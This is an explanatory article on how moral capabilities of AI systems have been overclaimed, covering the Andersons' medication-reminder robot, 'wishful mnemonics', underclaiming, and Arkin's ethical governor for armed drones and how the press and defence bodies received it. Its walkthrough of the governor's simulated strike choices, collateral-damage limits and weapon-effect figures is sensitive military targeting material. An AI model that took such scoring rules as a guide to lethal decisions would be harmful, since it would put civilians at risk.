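# How overclaiming moral capabilities in AI research shaped funding, regulation and public expectations

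## What it means to overclaim a moral capability

Researchers in machine ethics, a field shared by philosophy and computer science that took shape in the 2000s, try to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. The systems that they and other AI researchers have built do fairly narrow things. They follow coded rules, predict how people will judge a moral question, or produce answers that readers like. But journalists, officials and sometimes the researchers themselves have described these systems as machines that reason ethically. People who award grants, draft laws or plan weapons read those descriptions and may act on them.

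An example from 2010 shows the gap. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a toddler-sized humanoid robot called Nao to remind patients to take their medicine. As they explained in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, an overseer, typically a physician, enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how soon, and the greatest good the drug could do and how long before the patient loses that good. The software turns these into running scores for three duties: benefiting the patient, preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The robot issues a reminder when the scores reach a point specified by a stored rule, and emails the overseer if the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons wrote that the robot could so far choose among only a few options.

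The rule grew out of earlier work on a program for advising doctors. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) studied a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each option from −2 to +2 on the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. In one case, a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. Accepting therefore trails by 4 on each of the first two duties and leads by 3 on autonomy. The ethicists judged that the doctor should accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own. From four such cases, and the same four with the options swapped, a learning program worked out a set of thresholds that also covered the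 other 14 of the 18 possible cases. One threshold favours any option that leads by 3 or more on autonomy, whatever the other scores. Under the whole rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal when it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

The rule the Andersons gave in the magazine has no condition about full autonomy, and none of the five inputs they list concerns a patient's reasons for refusing. A man with a religious objection and a man who believes a false rumour about the drug would produce the same scores. The moral judgement in the system comes from the ethicists who settled the training cases, the researchers who chose the duties and the scale, and the physician who enters the numbers.

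UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, a university news story, presented the Andersons' work as new: "They've programmed a robot to behave ethically." In India, Oneindia ran a story headlined *Now, a robot that makes morally sound decisions!* (2010), but it ended by acknowledging that nobody knew what the machine would do if a patient promised to take a pill and then didn't.

Four terms help describe how claims about the robot changed between the ward and the headline. A demonstration is what people have seen a system do under stated conditions. A capability claim is a statement about what the system can do, and it nearly always covers more than the demonstration, because people want systems that also work in cases their makers didn't try. An overclaim credits a system with more than its demonstration supports, and an underclaim credits it with less than the evidence supports. The Andersons'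 work supports the claim that "this robot times reminders by a rule that fits ethicists' verdicts on one dilemma". Saying that "this robot makes morally sound decisions", without mentioning the task, is an overclaim.

Neither term accuses anyone of lying. A claim can be an overclaim when it is made even if it later comes true, and an overclaim can consist entirely of true statements. Gordon Johnson, formerly of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, told the New York Times that robots don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't forget their orders. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, pointed out that the same is true of a landmine and a washing machine. Johnson's statements sound like praise only because the listener is already picturing a soldier.

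### Wishful mnemonics

Much of the gap between Nao and its headline comes from vocabulary, a problem AI researchers were warned about early. Programmers name parts of a program to remind themselves what the parts are for. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) called such a name a wishful mnemonic when it refers to a human ability that the author hopes the program has. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, for example, assumes what the program was meant to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested naming the loop something like G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

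After this renaming, a researcher can still conclude that the program has a moral capability, but has to argue for it. If we rename the duties in the Andersons' software A, B and C, and call its "ethical principle" G0034, we are left with a rule that turns five inputs and the passing of time into a reminder, an email or no action. One could still argue that G0034 captures a small piece of medical ethics, because it came from ethicists' verdicts and extended sensibly to cases outside the training set. It would be much harder to argue that G0034 makes a robot morally sound.

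Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the point from programs to the tests that researchers run on them. A high score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation can lead to headlines that computers understand language better than people do, but it shows success only on a limited version of that skill, sometimes achieved through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell also addressed the defence that every specialist knows such words are shorthand. The public doesn't know this, and in Mitchell's view the shorthand also shapes how specialists think about their own systems.

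Moral words imply more than most words do. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who was arguing for a ban on robots that select and attack human targets by themselves, called "ethical" and "humane" linguistic Trojan horses. They suggest that a robot has kindness, mercy and responsibility, though nothing in its program corresponds to these qualities. He was mainly criticizing the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, including the ethical governor, a software component that blocks a robot's use of force when coded rules forbid it.

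The philosopher Colin Allen, co-author with Wendell Wallach of *Moral Machines*, had used the phrase "artificial moral agents" and knew that critics thought it excused people from responsibility for what their machines did. In an interview in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) replied that the phrase might sound jarring and so remind users not to overestimate the machine. That is possible, and it may happen among philosophers, but the coverage of Nao offers little support for it because the headline included no such reminder.

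A language model's output already contains the words people use for thinking and caring, so it can suggest those capacities without a programmer naming a subroutine after them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that even an ordinary sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. They ask researchers to separate observable performance from claims about the capacities beneath it. McDermott asked for the same thing, but it is harder to do with language models because researchers can't replace the words in the output with a neutral label such as G0034.

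### Operational and functional morality

Writers on robot ethics distinguish operational morality, the ethical use of a machine by the people who design, order and deploy it, from functional morality, the machine's own capacity to make moral decisions. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) observes that Isaac Asimov's robot stories assume functional morality, which works well as entertainment but neglects the decisions and investments of the people behind the robot.

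Sharkey gives the example of a care home whose unscrupulous owner saves money by turning down the heating in winter, causing elderly residents to develop hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed permanently at a safe temperature. The device now reliably keeps the residents warm, as morality requires. Hardly anyone would call it an ethical thermostat, or say that it behaved unethically if somebody tampered with the setting. People made the moral decision, and they use the thermostat to enforce it. Sharkey grants that a robot is more complex than a thermostat, but holds that both follow instructions that people wrote in advance, so a robot's programmed movements are no more ethical behaviour than the thermostat's clicks.

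This shows that good results and perfect obedience to a good rule are not enough to establish a moral ability, which undermines many headlines. It doesn't show that no machine could have one. That depends on whether added complexity can ever amount to a difference in kind, and Allen and Sharkey disagree about this. Allen did not intend a hard line between operational and functional morality. In a closed setting with few options, designers can foresee the situations and specify the right action for each, and the machine's morality is operational. In more open settings with less supervision, the machine has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose among options accordingly. To that extent its morality is functional, though it may still fall well short of a human being's.

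Nao sits close to the operational end of Allen's scale. It has a handful of options and one kind of task, and the learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software. It does weigh three considerations where a thermostat measures one, and someone who thinks weighing is central to ethics will see that as a first step. Sharkey would see a more complicated thermostat. The two can agree on every fact of the demonstration and still disagree about whether to call Nao ethical.

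Calling a machine ethical has practical consequences because it affects whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong. When the heating fails, an inspector asks who set the dial, but that kind of question is easier to skip when the machine has been described as ethical.

### From the paper to the official document

An overclaim can enter at five points: the research paper, the press release, the headline, the later author who cites the work, and the official document. Careful wording at one point does not prevent an overclaim at the next. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) states in its abstract that a machine could abstract an ethical principle and use it to guide its behaviour "at least in a limited domain". The university's announcement and the Indian headline omit that qualification.

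The researchers were not always careful, either. The 2006 paper limits its main result to "a constrained domain", then concludes in the next sentence that one can train a machine to make ethical decisions. In *Scientific American*, the Andersons added that properly trained machines might behave more ethically than many human beings. They hedged this as a hope for the future, but a press officer could have turned it into a headline with little exaggeration.

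Authors who cite research can claim much more for it than the researchers did. Sharkey pointed out that the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had written that leading roboticists were creating algorithms for two principles of the law of war: distinguishing combatants from civilians, and weighing civilian losses against military advantage. The one roboticist they named was Arkin. According to Sharkey, Arkin had discussed both principles without conducting research on either, and had only suggested that machines would one day be able to apply them. Sharkey was campaigning against the weapons that Anderson and Waxman were defending, so this is an opponent's reading, but it is specific enough to check against Arkin's book.

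A documentary trace is a passage in a policy, funding or purchasing document that cites or repeats a claim. The trace alone does not prove that the claim influenced the decision, and evidence of influence comes in four grades.

The best evidence that a claim influenced a decision is a written statement from officials that they are funding, buying or regulating something because machines can do, or soon will do, what the claim describes. Officials sometimes give such reasons to justify a choice they have already made, but the reasons at least show which arguments they expected to be persuasive.

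Officials may also discuss a claim and reject it. Sharkey quotes a July 2012 report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board discussed functional morality, with reference to Arkin's work, and concluded that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". A history that counted only mentions would wrongly treat this report as evidence that officials accepted the claim.

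Recurrence is weaker evidence that a claim has spread. The same people may work in the laboratory and sit on the advisory panel, or a distinctive phrase may reappear without a citation. This suggests how the claim could have spread, but people can repeat a phrase without believing it, and two documents may have taken it from a third. The same person may also be the source of both. Sharkey criticises a 2011 article on governing military robots for the remark that designers can build robots without emotions that cloud their judgement. Arkin co-wrote that article, so finding his views there doesn't show that they had spread.

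In the last case, a programme or a law follows a claim, and nothing but timing connects them. This proves little. Both may have the same cause. Mitchell describes waves of enthusiasm for AI since the 1950s, with bold predictions and generous funding rising and collapsing together. In a good year, almost any claim will be followed by a grant somewhere. The funding may also have come before the claim. When Arkin wrote in 2009 that robots could be more humane than soldiers, he called this a thesis of his ongoing research for the US Army, so the Army was already funding the work. And a funder can pay for research into a question without accepting anyone's answer to it. Allen thought the US Army and Navy were supporting work on ethical robots because some officers were worried about the ethics, though he admitted that a cynic would call it cover.

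### Underclaiming

A standard that covered only exaggeration would reward people for understating what machines can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned language researchers that, in reacting against hype, they had begun to make false statements implying that the best systems were much less capable than they were.

Most often, researchers presented an old failure as a current one. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding misleading sentences to a reading test lowered the scores of the leading programs. The best of them scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models and found that none examined a model newer than summer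 2019.

Other underclaims came from tests that researchers had built from questions a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test, however good it is. Others came from applying a philosophical argument too broadly. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system which learns from text alone cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between words and the world outside language. Bowman found the argument convincing under that definition, but later authors wrongly cited it as a prediction of how well a system would translate or answer questions.

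It is easy to make the same mistake about morality. Freire and colleagues conclude that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current language models lack it. Someone who repeats this as "language models give bad moral answers" falsely presents a conclusion based on a definition as a test result. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral philosopher complains that many recent papers on how models handle moral and other norms focus on limitations, which do matter, and overlook how remarkable the systems' progress is.

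Bowman worried largely about practical consequences. A company that sees a system work well every day will stop listening to researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and will then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased. Underclaiming also leaves everyone less prepared for capable systems. Bowman did not think this excused hype, and proposed that researchers reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. The rule deliberately covers only failures, because developers usually preserve a model's successes in the next generation and try to fix its failures.

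Claims by the sceptics cited here also need dates. Mitchell's criticism of tests named after general abilities still holds, but the statement that AI systems were still far from having those abilities was about the systems of 2021.

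## Following coded rules: the ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It was the main target of Sharkey's complaint about "ethical" and "humane" machines. Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone. The governor compared each proposed attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocked any attack that broke one. Arkin also made a much larger claim, that robots could eventually fight more ethically than soldiers.

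The US Department of Defense funded the work through the Army Research Office. Georgia Tech announced the award, $290,000 over three years, in *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006), and also mentioned the abuses at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards mistreated detainees. The project's final report, Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described an artificial "conscience" and robots that "can perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions". The Army's money therefore supported the hope of more humane robots as well as the software, although according to a standard notice on the report's cover, the views are Arkin's and not official policy.

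### How the governor works

Arkin took the word "governor" from the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. Each time the robot's controller, the software that turns sensor readings into actions, proposes to use lethal force, his governor converts the sensor data, the details of the target and the mission's map and orders into a new set of short true-or-false statements. One might be that the target is inside a kill zone, an area where the robot has permission to attack, and another that the target is near a hospital.

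It then looks up the rules in force. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has an explanation for people to read and a formula for the software to evaluate. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, and the design calls for special two-key permission to change them. Rules for a particular mission go in a temporary store. One permanent rule, which protects cultural property, applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

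The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If none applies, it checks the obligations and allows the attack only if at least one calls for it. A robot with permission to shoot but no order to do so therefore holds its fire. When the governor blocks an attack, it tells the operator and the robot's planning software which rule was responsible, and the robot continues its mission.

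An attack that passes both checks still needs a weapon and a place to release it. The governor starts with the weapon rated most effective against the target. It considers the release points that would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the building damage and casualties for each of the rest. Arkin's group called the total "carnage". The governor picks the release point with the lowest total. If that total is acceptable for a target of this importance, the governor stops without trying the remaining weapons. If the total is too high, or if every release point would break a prohibition, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon is left.

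The prototype limited collateral damage according to a military necessity score from 1 to 5. It allowed no damage at 1, low damage at 2, medium damage at 3 and 4, and high damage at 5. Arkin's group acknowledged that it had made up these limits for the demonstration.

In this system, an attack is "ethical" if an order requires it, it breaks none of the prohibitions somebody has entered, and its expected damage is within a limit somebody has set. This definition is clear enough to program, but much narrower than what most people mean by "ethical."

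### A cemetery and a convoy

The group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unpiloted plane carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The plane flew a fixed route over two kill zones, looking for enemy soldiers and vehicles to attack. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop. They gave the small groups of enemies in the simulation a military necessity score of 2.

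In one scenario, the plane identifies enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks it under the rule on cultural property, because the software classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark and the target as near it.

Many people would want this outcome, but the rule that produced it depends on the location, not the funeral. If the same mourners had gathered in an open field in the same kill zone, the rule would not have applied, and the governor would have stopped the attack only if another prohibition covered it.

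The other scenario involves more arithmetic. An enemy convoy has stopped in the second kill zone with a hospital a short distance to its west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition covers the convoy itself, and one of the mission's obligations is that enemy convoys must be engaged, so the governor begins its search for a weapon. For a convoy of two to four vehicles, the researchers had invented these figures:

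| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor tries the GBU-12 first because it has the highest rating. Some release points would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than a necessity of 2 allows. The search finds a point that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may die, but the expected casualties are low enough for the governor to permit the attack.

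The search never reaches the Hellfire missile. The circle in which the missile would harm non-combatants has one ten-thousandth the area of the bomb's, so the missile might well have spared the taxi, but it would probably have failed to destroy the convoy. A commander could defend choosing the bomb. But if someone had scored the convoy's military necessity at 1, the software would have rejected that release point, because that score allows no collateral damage. The researchers were inconsistent about what the score meant, calling the necessity relatively low when they set it and moderate when they described the convoy.

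### What the simulation assumed

In both scenarios, the objects in the plane's view are already correctly identified. Arkin's group called accurate target discrimination, the ability to tell a legitimate target from everything else, a major assumption of the research, and expected other people's work on sensors to provide it one day. Sharkey therefore described the governor as a back-end system that could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. That is a fair description of the prototype, but he went too far in writing that it had no inference engine, a component that draws conclusions from rules and facts. It had a simple one, a logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp.

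No soldier faced the same scenarios, so the simulation couldn't show whether the governor did better or worse than a person. It showed that a machine given correct descriptions of a scene can check them against some of the laws of war in a sensible order and pick a less destructive place to drop a bomb. Whether or not this is called ethics, it could be useful to an air force.

Arkin told the Army that the project had completed all of its goals. The governor was one of several components. Another, the ethical adaptor, was supposed to change the robot's behaviour after something had gone wrong, using what Arkin called a model of guilt. Sharkey explained how this worked. Guilt is a single number, Vguilt, which rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, and the system relies on people to tell it about violations. The rule is:

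If Vguilt > Maxguilt, then Pl-ethical = ∅

Here Maxguilt is a fixed threshold and Pl-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot. Once the running total of guilt passes the threshold, that set is empty and the robot stops firing. Sharkey suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. A weapon that shuts down after repeated mistakes is a good idea, but guilt ordinarily requires knowing that one was responsible for something, and keeping a running total doesn't require that knowledge. Sharkey also objected to Arkin's claim that a system which strictly follows the laws of war exhibits compassion for civilians. He replied that by that standard his refrigerator is compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

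### In the news

Arkin stated the larger claim with varying degrees of caution. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, a 2009 magazine article, he predicted that robots would ultimately behave more humanely than people under the same stress, and added that "the key word here is ultimately". In an interview with HistoryNet, he said robots could exercise better ethical judgment than soldiers, but qualified this with "I'm not talking 2008". In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article, he did not expect perfectly ethical robots but was "convinced that they can perform more ethically than human soldiers". All three statements are forecasts, not results from the prototype.

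Reporters could easily have found the caveats. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), a January post on a widely read security blog, reproduced the closing section of Arkin's design report from the previous year. Arkin had described these first steps as "very preliminary" and thought it "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. One reader commented that the work was interesting but that the spin might hold it back, and proposed replacing the word "ethics" with "rules of engagement". That change would have removed the wishful mnemonic and most of the news value.

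The following month, the trade publication Route Fifty reported in *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) that Arkin had formulated "a machine-ready algorithm for ethical behavior". At the time, Arkin had a design and planned to spend two years working out the details. That November, the New York Times published an article by Cornelia Dean headlined "A Soldier, Taking Orders From Its Ethical Judgment Center", which is listed among the news stories on *No Evil Robots*, a web page opposed to building such machines. The headline calls the robot a soldier and presents a check on proposed attacks as an inner faculty that gives it orders.

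A week later the Daily Telegraph went further. Its story, which a security mailing list circulated as Shipman's *DOD wants to build ethical Terminators?* (2008), opened by saying that the American military planned to build robot soldiers that "will not be able to commit war crimes". It put US spending on autonomous systems at $4 billion by 2010, nearly 14,000 times Arkin's award, and explained the spending by saying that robots would not succumb to fear or the desire for vengeance. Armed forces want autonomous machines for many reasons, and Arkin listed several, including lower cost, longer range and faster attacks, but a Telegraph reader would have thought that the ethical argument justified the whole budget.

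The New York Times Magazine included the project in its annual review of ideas in December 2009. *"Guilty Robots" in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the item by Dara Kerr, which invited readers to imagine robots that obey Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative and act "with a sense of moral duty". Kant's principle requires people to ask whether they could will that everyone act on the same rule, but the governor doesn't examine its rules. When it chooses where to drop a bomb, it adds up damage and casualties. Arkin's group described this method as utilitarian, and utilitarianism is the usual rival to Kant's ethics. The title "Guilty Robots" comes from Arkin's name for the running total kept by the ethical adaptor.

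Other coverage was more careful. *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (MSNBC, 2009) said Arkin was "in the first stages" of developing the governor. New Scientist's reports changed over time, judging by the summaries Arkin's university posted. The summary in Georgia Tech (2008) said robots "will be less likely" than soldiers to break the ethical conventions of war. The one in Georgia Tech (2009) said such robots were many years away, "could be" more ethical than soldiers and would feel no sympathy for anyone.

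Sharkey wrote in 2012 that the ethical robot soldier appeared in the press almost weekly, and he worried about the effect on lawmakers and generals. Arkin had also presented the work to military audiences. He listed 26 talks in the final report, including one to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots and one to a Pentagon workshop on autonomy. So officials did not have to rely on newspapers to learn about the governor, and several had the chance to question its designer.

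### The argument for robot soldiers

Arkin's case for robot soldiers, which does not depend on the prototype, is that they could come to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He argues that human soldiers commit abuses, often out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and that robots have none of these feelings. He also argues that programmers can write the laws of war, which nations have already agreed on, into software, and that sensors will eventually be good enough for a robot to apply them.

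Arkin's evidence about soldiers is strong and comes mainly from a 2006 survey by the Surgeon General's Office of American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported having mistreated civilians, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines). Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

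Sharkey accepts that some soldiers behave badly and calls Arkin's motive well meaning, but he objects that we can't infer from human failings whether a machine would do better. He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, and on better training, monitoring and accountability. Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes partly supports Sharkey, because it includes poor training, unclear orders and weak leadership after rapid turnover of officers, all of which an army can work on without robots. Arkin could reply that armies have already had a long time to try. He thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even trained ones, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle.

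Robots don't get angry, but the more interesting advantage in Arkin's account is that they need not protect themselves. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, whereas a commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it. Arkin adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore information that doesn't fit what they expect. He believes this tendency contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

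Sharkey's remark about the washing machine deals with the lack of emotion but not with the point about waiting, which concerns how commanders could use a robot and doesn't require the robot to have any moral ability. Another problem is that the people who command robots still have emotions. Arkin mentioned this himself in a list of objections to his own proposal, which included the risks that reckless or immoral people would override the robot's restraints and that the military would use research on ethical robots to justify other political agendas.

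### Coding the laws of war

Sharkey contests the claim about coding more directly. A computer can carry out any procedure that is specified in enough detail, Sharkey argues, but nobody has specified what a civilian is in that much detail. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A programmer can quickly turn "do not attack civilians" into a formula but still have no way to tell when it applies.

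Sharkey also distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one in the legal principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The easy problem is how to limit the harm once someone has decided to attack, by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. Software can help with this, and the US military already had a program for it called bugsplat. Sharkey imagines an attack near a school with 200 children in it, where the right software might mean that 50 die instead of 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, which requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage that may be uncertain, and considering whether the attack will turn the local population against the attacker. Sharkey argues that this is a qualitative judgement for an accountable human commander.

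In the convoy scenario, searching for a release point solves the easy problem, so Sharkey was wrong to write that Arkin was not doing research on proportionality. The hard problem would be deciding whether destroying this convoy is worth the lives of the people in the taxi. The governor's answer to this comes from the score of 2 and the limits attached to it, which people chose before the plane found the convoy.

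Arkin could reply that this is how it should be. In a chapter for a collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he explained that the governor permits an attack only when a human commander has imposed an obligation to make it. That keeps a person involved in the hard problem. It also weakens the case for calling the robot ethical, because the commander makes the moral judgement and the robot carries it out. The commander in the scenario has ordered attacks on enemy convoys in general, without knowing that a taxi would be beside this one.

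Several lawyers and philosophers, including some who admired Arkin, shared Sharkey's doubts about coding. *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, includes comments from two human rights lawyers. Sarah Knuckey called the research path-breaking but pointed out that lawyers had spent a decade arguing over what basic terms such as "direct participation in hostilities" mean. Philip Alston considered it an indispensable reference point, but thought the Pentagon's funding of Arkin had helped to soothe the consciences of people who wanted to minimise their own side's casualties and maximise the enemy's. Alston offered no evidence of whose conscience it had soothed, so his comment about the claim's influence is only a suspicion.

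The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is a mistake to design the governor as if ethics were a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Whether a killing is murder depends on concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and in Sparrow's view no machine could apply these reliably without something like human general intelligence. Arkin had suggested that a human operator could watch the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that waiting for an operator gives up the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. A robot that calls for help only in difficult cases must be able to recognise them, which takes as much moral understanding as resolving them.

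In his 2013 article *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin answers that a robot doesn't need a human being's full moral faculties, only what he calls bounded morality, enough to follow the law in narrow and well-understood situations. This answer is reasonable, but the claim that a robot can follow the law in a few kinds of operation is much weaker than the claim that it can be "more humane" than a soldier.

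### Seeing who is a civilian

All of this depends on perception. Sharkey wrote that a robot's cameras and other sensors might establish that something was a human being but not much else. He expected only limited progress within fifty years and suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond any computer, though he admitted that a surprise could prove him wrong. His prediction now looks too pessimistic in one respect, because software has become far better at recognising objects and people in images. But his best example, the Harpy, doesn't depend on image quality. This Israeli weapon circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at the radar if it isn't friendly. It can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. Sparrow adds that a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, may lie as still as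 one waiting in ambush.

Arkin never claimed to have solved the problems facing the ethical governor. His 2007 report, as Schneier reproduced it, listed four "daunting problems", none of them about perception. When Arkin published the list again in 2010, he added a fifth, the need for algorithms that can tell combatants from non-combatants. By 2013 he was calling the work "baby-steps" and denying that it offered anything an army could use in the field. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier, though, and compared the sceptics to people who might once have ruled out supersonic aircraft. In the UNODA chapter he judged that such machines were probably a decade or two away from the battlefield and that robots would not be moral agents "anytime soon".

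### Better than whom?

Arkin argues that if a robot breaks the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, it saves lives, and there may even be a moral duty to use it. Sparrow thinks the conduct of actual soldiers may be the wrong standard. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. We expect soldiers to spare civilians every time because they are able to, even though they often fail. On this view, it is wrong to send out a machine that is certain to fail sometimes, and the argument that robots would save lives works only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

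Arkin reported that 66% of the people he surveyed for the Army also favoured stricter ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots. 40% of the respondents said that an autonomous robot would itself bear significant responsibility for killing someone by mistake. Arkin disagrees. He holds that a human must always be responsible, and he designed a separate component, the responsibility advisor, to record who had accepted that responsibility before a mission. Sharkey doubts that blame would be so easy to assign, since the fault could lie with the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or someone who had tampered with the machine.

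Sparrow agrees with the critics about cities, where he expects robots will be unable to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones for the foreseeable future. But he concedes that autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people against submarines, warships, tanks and aircraft, which are much easier to recognise and have few civilians near them. He still supports a ban, because he thinks sending a machine to kill people shows a lack of respect for their humanity, however accurate the machine is.

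That concession helps Arkin less than it seems to. The abuses in the Surgeon General's survey took place in Iraq, where soldiers fought insurgents among civilians, and Arkin accepts that ethical robots won't be ready for that kind of war soon. He has in mind narrow tasks in wars between states. Two of the tasks mentioned in the New York Times Magazine, countering snipers and storming buildings, often take place in towns, where Sparrow thinks the problem is hardest. A submarine hunter could meet the standard much sooner, but it would do little to reduce the abuse of civilians because there are hardly any under the sea.

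## How defence and arms-control documents answered the idea of a moral machine

By 2012, lawyers, military advisers and campaigners were citing Arkin's work in the argument over whether to ban autonomous weapons. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban. Their Policy Review article, "Law and Ethics of Robot Soldiers", called Arkin's effort one of the most ambitious attempts to write algorithms for proportionality and for distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. It added that he "describes his work on both". Sharkey quotes this claim and was right that it was mistaken about distinction, but it was correct about proportionality.

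The error about distinction made Anderson and Waxman's argument look stronger than it was. One objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody would answer for a robot's crimes. They replied that trials after the event are only one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines "that would, if successful, reduce actual harms to civilians". The strength of this reply depends largely on how likely success is. Readers who believe that roboticists are already writing software to tell soldiers from civilians will think success likely and a ban harmful. They might think otherwise if they knew that Arkin was waiting for someone else to supply it. The article used a capability claim to argue about policy, but Anderson and Waxman were academics, and the article is not evidence that any official believed them.

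### The Pentagon's advisers

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that treating machines as moral reasoners "distracts" from designing rules of engagement, a remark Sharkey quoted. The complaint takes up one paragraph of a long chapter on technical problems, and a footnote to that paragraph cites Arkin's 2009 book.

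The board called the debate on robot ethics "theoretically interesting" but thought it had done harm by making people distrust unmanned systems. The debate implied that robots would reason without limits and that an autonomous machine was one that took a lot of initiative. (The board wrote that the debate increases "distrust and acceptance", evidently a slip.) The board also complained that many companies and programme managers seemed to treat autonomy as exempt from the ordinary responsibilities of designing and deploying machines. It insisted that designers must prepare for a robot's behaviour even when they can't predict it exactly.

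The board objected because it thought talk of moral robots got in the way of better design, not for humanitarian reasons. It counted faster adoption of unmanned systems among the benefits of such design. Elsewhere in the chapter, it explained that the range sensors on ground vehicles could not tell a bush from a rock, which is easier than telling a farmer from a fighter.

The board took its preferred idea, operational morality, from Murphy and Woods, whose article it cites in the same paragraph. In its advisory report, it had in effect sided with one group of roboticists against another. The report doesn't show what the whole department believed, and the Army had paid for Arkin's project. But the board plainly knew the claim, cited the man who made it and advised against thinking in those terms, which is better evidence than passing mentions would be.

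### Human Rights Watch and the case for a ban

*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Its chapter on how such weapons might be made to obey the law covers two proposals, the ethical governor and "strong AI", meaning machines with a general human capacity for abstract thought. The law professor John McGinnis hoped that robots with strong AI would become "a civilizing force in wars".

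Their account of the governor is fair. They explained its checks on each attack, listed the advantages Arkin expected over human soldiers, and noted that he considered it too early to know whether the mechanism could work. They then rejected the governor, partly by citing his own list of "daunting problems".

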